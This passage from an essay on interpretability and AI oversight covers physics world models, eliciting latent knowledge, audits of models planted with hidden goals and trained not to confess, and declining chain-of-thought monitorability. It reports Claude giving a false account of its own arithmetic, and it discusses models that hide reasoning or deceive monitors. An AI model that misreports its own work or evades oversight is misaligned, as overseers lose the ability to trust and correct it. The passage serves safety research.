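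For the orbits, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the only quantities needed to apply Newton's laws. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity. The predictions were poor, so they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find which law the predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and it returned a different formula for each of four other samples. A simple model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

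One objection is that the orbits may not contain enough information to calculate the force. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does, so Newton couldn't have calculated that force from the positions either. The researchers' other experiments partly answer this objection. For the planets of our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on both masses. The search then returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

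The five formulas show that the transformer's predictions follow no stable law, but they don't show that it calculates terms such as the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The search had to return a formula, and it could use only addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials. If the predictions are simply bad, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit the errors.

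A more basic difficulty is that the transformer could have a coherent method that isn't Newton's. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that fits an ellipse and moves the planet along it would predict orbits extremely well without using forces. It would then have to learn forces from scratch during fine-tuning, and might learn them badly. The researchers acknowledge that their probe can only compare a network with a world model that someone has specified. Running it again with the shape, size and period of each ellipse in place of Newton's quantities would help test whether the transformer uses this other method.

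Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the probe measures what the transformer can easily learn next, not whether an explanation is faithful to what it was computing before. This matters because people use such models as a starting point for new tasks. In Othello, models that did better on the probe also tended to learn new facts about the board more accurately. For someone who hopes to learn physics from a network, the result is a warning that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee a law that carries over to other problems.

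### Fluids and atomic nuclei

Researchers who do look inside physics models have had mixed results. Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids, plasmas and similar materials move. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) examines how it handles shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and curl up into whirls. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer in the middle of the network and got 22,528 features. To decide which to examine, they ranked the features by how closely their total activity followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid swirls.

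The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about 10% of the features passed the researchers' significance test, so passing it was weak evidence about any one feature. The test may also have been too lenient, because it compared each correlation with those obtained after shuffling the enstrophy values in time. Enstrophy changes gradually, so any feature that merely drifts up or down over a simulation will correlate better with the real values than with the shuffled ones.

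Some features looked meaningful at first. One activated on the same bands of fluid in two different simulations at an early time step, but the resemblance was gone by the later ones. Others responded to one vortex and ignored a similar one. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't say whether the problem is in Walrus or in their tools, since they examined one layer with one autoencoder. They also made no interventions. They conclude that people should be cautious about what such models have learned, and that it may be better to start with simpler models and scale up.

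Nuclear physics has produced a more encouraging case. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the number of protons, Z, and the number of neutrons, N. One of these properties is the binding energy, the energy it takes to pull a nucleus apart. Since the 1930s, physicists have estimated it with a formula that treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = Z + N, it is

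E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + pairing

The first term grows with the nucleus's volume, and the second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The third accounts for protons repelling each other, and the fourth for the loss of stability from having unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term accounts for the greater stability of nuclei in which both numbers are even.

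The researchers found the directions along which the activations in the last hidden layer varied most. The main one closely matched the volume term of the liquid-drop formula. Another alternated between even and odd numbers, as the pairing term does. A third formed a staircase pattern that the formula doesn't contain. It resembles a correction from the later shell model, in which nuclei are unusually stable if they have certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 28 or 50.

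The match with the volume term was almost bound to appear, because the network's output is a weighted sum of these activations and the volume term makes up most of the binding energy. The staircase is better evidence, because the network was not given the magic numbers as input and could have spread that correction over many directions. But the researchers found these matches by comparing many directions with many known terms. A resemblance also doesn't show how the network computes the quantity.

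The researchers did intervene on an earlier stage, where the networks arrange the numbers of protons and neutrons along a helix, much as language models do with ordinary numbers. Stretching the helix raised the predictions by a roughly constant amount per particle, as a larger volume term would. Widening it acted like a larger penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The paper's conclusion presents this as a full description of the algorithm, but in its appendix the picture "is not completely clear yet". A network trained without weight decay did about as well with no helix at all, so the task doesn't require one.

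The most interesting result is one that matches no known term. Using symbolic regression on two of the directions, Kitouni and colleagues obtained a new formula:

E = c₁(−0.09 + Z²/10⁶) · [A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + c₂ · 0.97ᴺ + c₃

The new formula's typical error is about 4,600 keV (a unit of energy), compared with 8,000 for the liquid-drop formula on the same nuclei. Searching for a formula directly in the data gave much worse results, so the network had organised the problem in a way that helped the search. The researchers concede that the new formula is harder to interpret than the old one, though anyone can calculate with it. It may contain an unfamiliar physical idea, or the sine may just be a convenient way to bend a curve.

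### An unknown method or a patchwork

When no known method fits a network, the network may be using an unfamiliar method or a set of rules that each work for some inputs. Researchers can start to determine which before they have a candidate method to test.

Researchers could start by counting how many numbers the network needs to carry forward. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, which studies transformers that learn from synthetic datasets how to fill in missing values in new ones. They trained one of these networks only on data from decision trees, which contain no waves, and it still encoded the frequency of a wave. Copying the 16 directions most closely related to frequency, out of 192, from one run to another had 68% of the effect of copying everything, compared with 6% for 16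 random directions. In untrained networks, a linear probe could hardly read the frequency. On real data, where nobody knew which quantity mattered, 64 directions usually carried 85–95% of the effect. That is a third of the total, so it isn't a very compact summary.

The spring with friction suits this approach better, because three numbers, ω₀, γ and Δt, describe everything about it except its current state. Researchers could look for the smallest set of directions that, when copied from a run on one spring to a run on another, makes the transformer continue the second run as if it came from the first spring. If the same three or four directions work for every spring, the transformer has a compact summary, whether or not anyone can name its parts. If lightly and heavily damped springs need different sets, the computation looks more like a patchwork of separate methods.

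A network's errors can also help identify its method. For short time steps, the error of a Taylor expansion that stops at the third correction grows with the fourth power of the step, so doubling the step makes the error about 16 times larger. Errors in other numerical methods follow similar laws. If a transformer's errors grew this regularly for all kinds of springs, it would probably be using an approximation of this type, even if an unpublished one. Errors that varied irregularly from one range of springs to the next would suggest separate rules. Repeating the test on several networks trained from different starting points, as the DEERNet team did, would help because rules that arose by accident are less likely to cover the same ranges each time.

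An intervention on the orbit model could use the law that connects an orbit's size to its period. Around a given sun, an orbit four times as large takes eight times as long. Suppose researchers find the directions that encode an orbit's size and edit them to quadruple that size. If the network has a general method, the planet should move onto the wider path and slow down by the right amount. A patchwork might put it on the wider path at the wrong speed, or get the speed right only for orbits like those of the planets most common in its training data.

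## What each kind of explanation offers an overseer of superhuman models

Researchers can check an orbit model's predictions against Kepler's laws. People who oversee a model more capable than themselves will often have no such standard, but they still have to decide whether to rely on the model. They will want to know whether a particular answer is right, whether the model will fail badly on some rare input, and whether it is pursuing a goal it hides. An explanation that settles one of these questions may not help with the others.

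### Checking an answer without explaining the model

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An auctioneer who doesn't know what a ReLU is can still confirm that 7 is the higher of two bids by checking that it equals one bid and is not below the other.

The same goes for some of the hardest problems that models have solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take almost 600 days. But the day after its release, following several independent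 checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

If Claude wrote a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could verify it without explaining Claude's computation. They would have to trust the program that checks the steps and confirm that the formal statement, which is far shorter than the proof, really is the Riemann hypothesis. Because the check doesn't depend on how Claude came up with the steps or whether it had a hidden aim, people would learn nothing from it about what Claude will do on its next task.

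No program can check that a new drug is safe or that a ten-year plan will work, so an overseer may want to know the reasons for the answer. A concept-level explanation is the most useful kind here, and it can help even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which was false, but anyone who follows those steps can see that the answer must be 95. The danger is that an argument may be persuasive but contain a flaw the overseer can't spot, which becomes more likely as the gap in ability between the model and the overseer grows.

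An algorithm-level explanation shows where a method is reliable. Someone who knows how the bid network works will trust it with positive bids but not with negative ones. A mechanistic estimate gives the model's average accuracy, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. A pragmatist might measure the model's confidence instead. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct.

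### Failures too rare to see in tests

If a model handles n random inputs without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure, and even at that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day could fail daily.

An algorithm-level explanation can help an overseer find failures that nobody has seen. For example, understanding the bracket circuit led researchers to failures on long nested lists. But such an explanation covers only one circuit, and a failure might start in a part of the network that nobody has explained. Written descriptions of activations are less suited to finding unseen failures because they capture themes more reliably than details, and a rare trigger is usually a detail.

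ARC wants to use mechanistic estimates for exactly this purpose, and ARC proposes a scheme with two parts:

1. Build a catastrophe detector C, which reads an output of the model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't.
2. Search for a distribution of inputs x that makes the average of C(M(x)) as high as possible, while training M to make it as low as possible.

That average is the probability of a catastrophe, and sampling can't measure it when it is tiny. In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. They might be that an email contains a password, that it goes to a stranger, and that the user won't see it. If each condition holds for one output in a million, and the three are independent, then all of them hold together with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to establish this. Estimating the conditions separately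 takes about three million runs, or fewer if the estimator also has an explanation of each condition. (A million runs would turn up each condition about once, so the result is rough.)

This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. A model that was trying to steal the password would meet all three, and the true probability could then be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC's estimators assume that the explanation includes every connection, so an explanation that missed this one would give a reassuring but badly wrong number. A proof would rule out this error, but proofs don't work for large networks, so ARC offers an estimate of rare failures there, not a strict bound.

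No person needs to understand the explanation, but someone has to supply the catastrophe detector, C. ARC suggests building it from a group of GPT-5s that investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious, but concedes that a smarter model could fool it. The estimate might then be perfectly accurate and still useless, because it gives the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe, which may be far lower than the probability that one occurs.

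People can define some failures precisely enough to rule this out, such as "the output is lower than one of the bids." "The model has helped someone to steal a diamond" is much harder to define that precisely, because it depends on what happens in the world after the output.

### Aims and algorithms

An overseer who knows that a model runs a filter still knows very little about the model's aims. DEERNet's filters would work equally well in a laboratory trying to cure a disease and in one trying to spread it. Reversing the sign of every score in a chess program that searches ahead makes it play to lose, but the search stays the same. Someone could therefore explain the search, and with it most of the computation, without knowing whether the program is playing to win or to lose.

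Algorithm-level explanations can still help find hidden aims. One might show that a model compares several plans and picks the one with the highest score, which would be a good reason to investigate the score. But someone has to connect the score to a human concept before anyone can say that it is higher for plans people won't notice.

"Deception" needs several connections of this kind. Roughly, a model deceives someone if it represents an answer as false and gives it because the person will believe it. Truth and belief are human concepts, and a network need not store either in a form anyone would recognise. A mechanistic estimate has the same difficulty, because estimating how often a model deceives people requires a formal definition of deception.

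### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an ARC report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed a version of the problem that concerns only facts, not aims. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera would show after each sequence. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

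One sequence of actions might keep a robber out. Another might let the robber swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce video that looks just as good. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system could find a way around those too. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, it must in some sense use information about the hacking. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such information.

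The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly. The trouble is that two very different reporters would both be perfect on the simple cases:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's information about the diamond and converts it into an answer.
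- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer to train on.

The direct translator converts the model's quantities into human ones, and it doesn't require the model to use human concepts. For example, the bid network's first neuron holds a's lead, so we can find out whether a wins by checking whether that neuron is above zero. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that stores what is at each point in space and has no category for "inside the vault". A translator could go through the points, find the diamond, and check whether that point lies within the walls. So we might still get honest answers to human questions from a network that matches no human concept. Finding the translation could be far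 easier than explaining the whole computation, though the translation could be very long.

Christiano and colleagues went through a series of fixes and tried to imagine a case in which each would fail. These are some of them:

| Proposed fix | How a bad reporter could survive it |
|---|---|
| A person secretly plans the tampering and labels the video | It simulates a person who thinks of every trick that people know |
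| AI assistants first teach people more science | The predictor may have learned things that science would take much longer to reach |
| Prefer simpler reporters | If the predictor is huge, translating it may take a longer program than simulating a person |
| Prefer faster reporters | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training questions |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video | What people will believe may be settled before what happens is |

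The counterexample to the last fix is a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the robber has hacked the camera, but before the theft, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers as soon as it can will therefore say that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues also considered giving people the best predictive model that training could find and having them reason with it. This fails if the model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". They call this an ontology mismatch. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and people might not recognise them as categories at all. They worry less about an AI that represents only atoms, which they don't think is the most likely version.

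These are all worst cases, and a fix that fails in one of them might still work on every model anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues chose to judge fixes by worst cases because a method that works on today's models could fail just when models become able to outsmart people, leaving little time to find another.

### What researchers have tried since

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge within a year, or at least to see clearly why it was hard. The problem is still unsolved, though the difficulty is now better explained. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers both receive measurements of temperature, rain and wind, but nobody measures sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers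 about rain, but no reward can depend directly on whether the sun was shining. After training, an honest agent would give its best guess about the sunshine, while another agent would give whatever answer the developers would mark as true.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The paper's title overstates this result, since such training might still produce honest agents most of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine how an agent computes its answers, so interpretability researchers have a reason to try them.

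Some encouraging results show that models can hold information that their outputs don't reveal. According to *MechELK* (2026), Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers and found that the models still held the right ones internally. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports that Burns and colleagues found, without using labels, directions in a model's activations that track whether a statement is true.

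The results so far don't show that anyone can read off what a model knows when overseers can't check the answers. In the quirky models, the researchers knew the right answers and could check what they had found. *MechELK* warns that a probe may pick up surface statistics of the text rather than knowledge. The human simulator is also a problem, because a direction that means "people would call this true" agrees with one that means "this is true" on every statement researchers can check. An intervention could separate the two only if someone had a case in which they differ.

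*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead proposes training a model to behave appropriately under many standards of oversight, from poor to good. Users then ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal overseer. This might work, but the model must extend the pattern beyond the best overseer in its training, and it could learn to satisfy a slightly more careful human rather than an ideal overseer.

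ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes a way to avoid the translation. Normally, the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because there will be a diamond in the vault. If researchers had a formal explanation of how that forecast normally arises, a program could raise an alarm whenever the same forecast arose in some other way, and nobody would have to find "diamond" among the predictor's quantities.

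This is the third view's most direct answer to the question about hidden aims, and it would not require a definition of deception. But it would raise false alarms, because a clever new way to protect the diamond is as unusual as a clever way to steal it. It also needs a good formal explanation of a large trained network, and ARC's researchers are still trying to produce one for a network with 432 parameters.

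### Audits of models with planted secrets

Without a solution to ELK, developers audit models for hidden aims, and researchers can test these audits by first planting a secret in a model. Anthropic ran an early test of this kind, in which teams tried to find a model's hidden goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that more than one team succeeded and that some of those teams made good use of interpretability tools.

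Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let it chat with the model. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

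| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools involves looking inside the model being audited. A second language model wrote the varied prompts for all three. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

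The interpretability tools helped the auditor with some models. On average, five of the tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had the milder training against confessing. Activation oracles and a kind of steering based on confessions were among the best. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group of models. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the tougher training against confessing, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the auditor perform worse.

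The auditor was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up accurate evidence on its own and still not help, because the auditor used it too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. A more capable auditor might rank the tools differently. Three of the five interpretability tools also used activations from only 50 generic prompts, which might not trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

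AuditBench is good evidence that methods that need few resources should come first, as the DeepMind team recommends. It is weaker evidence about superhuman models. The researchers trained their models to show the hidden behaviour and checked that they did, so the right prompt could reveal it. A capable model with a real hidden behaviour might not show it until it had something to gain. The researchers also didn't test an algorithm-level explanation. Their tools offered words, features and directions, but none traced how a model produced its behaviour.

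Interpretability has helped audits more when researchers knew what they wanted to change, as with the steering vector for "this is a test" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How much rests on readable reasoning

The best evidence about a model's hidden aims has often been its own writing. Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this text can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only the model's actions.

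A model's written reasoning can help an overseer even though Claude's account of its own addition was false, because Claude gave that account after answering. When a problem takes more steps than a model can do internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation. The text is also in human language, which gives an overseer something close to a concept-level explanation without further analysis. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with endorsements from several rival companies, called this an opportunity for safety and warned that it might be fragile.

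The warning was right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), newer models can solve much harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

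OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the loss of readable reasoning to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. If so, the loss is partly a side effect of making models better, and companies can't easily avoid it. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but conclude that models will get harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent.

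*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), however, describes a training method that largely restored informative reasoning to models that had lost it, and improved it in models that hadn't. The method also made activation probes better at predicting the models' behavior. Developers should probably use methods like this. But a model that writes more informative reasoning may still do some thinking that it doesn't write down, and an overseer can't tell from the text how much is missing. The 25 experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether the effects of training a model to support oversight would carry over to real use.

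According to the same AISI report, current tools for reading activations work partly because today's models happen to represent things in ways people can interpret, and this too could change. If written reasoning declines, overseers will rely more on activations, where they may find fewer human concepts than they do now.

### Whether to require an explanation before release

Should a government or a company's own rules forbid the release of a powerful model until someone can explain in human concepts what it is doing and why?

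The best argument for such a rule is that a model with a hidden aim will behave well in tests, so some of the evidence about its aims has to come from inside the model. Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports this by showing that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty. Amodei compares testing for deceit by behaviour to finding a terrorist by asking people whether they are terrorists. The evidence also has to be in human concepts, because people have to judge whether a model's aims are acceptable, and no algorithm or estimate can do that for them. Amodei writes that it is "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, adds that companies shouldn't give up the ability to scrutinise AI in order to make it more capable. A rule would give them a reason to choose designs that people can read.

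The best argument against the rule is that nobody can meet it. No one has explained a leading model in this sense, so regulators would have to either ban all of them or accept something less than an explanation. People who want a ban have better arguments for it than the current limits of interpretability. If regulators accepted less, companies would have a strong incentive to supply fluent stories, which are easy to produce. The natural language autoencoders made false claims at a substantial rate, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 would have satisfied most readers. Companies might also train a model until its explanations looked good, which could teach the model to look good to the tool. *Monitorability Is Trainable* includes models whose written reasoning had become less informative because of similar pressure from a monitor.

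Amodei, one of the strongest advocates of understanding models, also opposed a mandate in 2025 because he thought it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Anthropic's goal at the time was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and the AuditBench results suggest that this is still some way off.

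The argument against the rule is stronger for now, but it applies to a demand for a complete explanation. The argument for the rule supports a narrower demand for evidence from inside the model about a few specific questions, such as whether it represents its answer as false or its situation as a test. A rule could require developers to plant hidden aims in copies of the model they want to release, train some of the copies to conceal them, and publish how often their auditors find the aims and how often they raise false alarms. The auditors could use words, circuits, estimates or prompts, as long as their success rate was high enough. Such a test would reward tools that work and give companies little credit for explanations that merely sound convincing. It would still miss any aim too unlike the planted ones, including aims that people have no words for.
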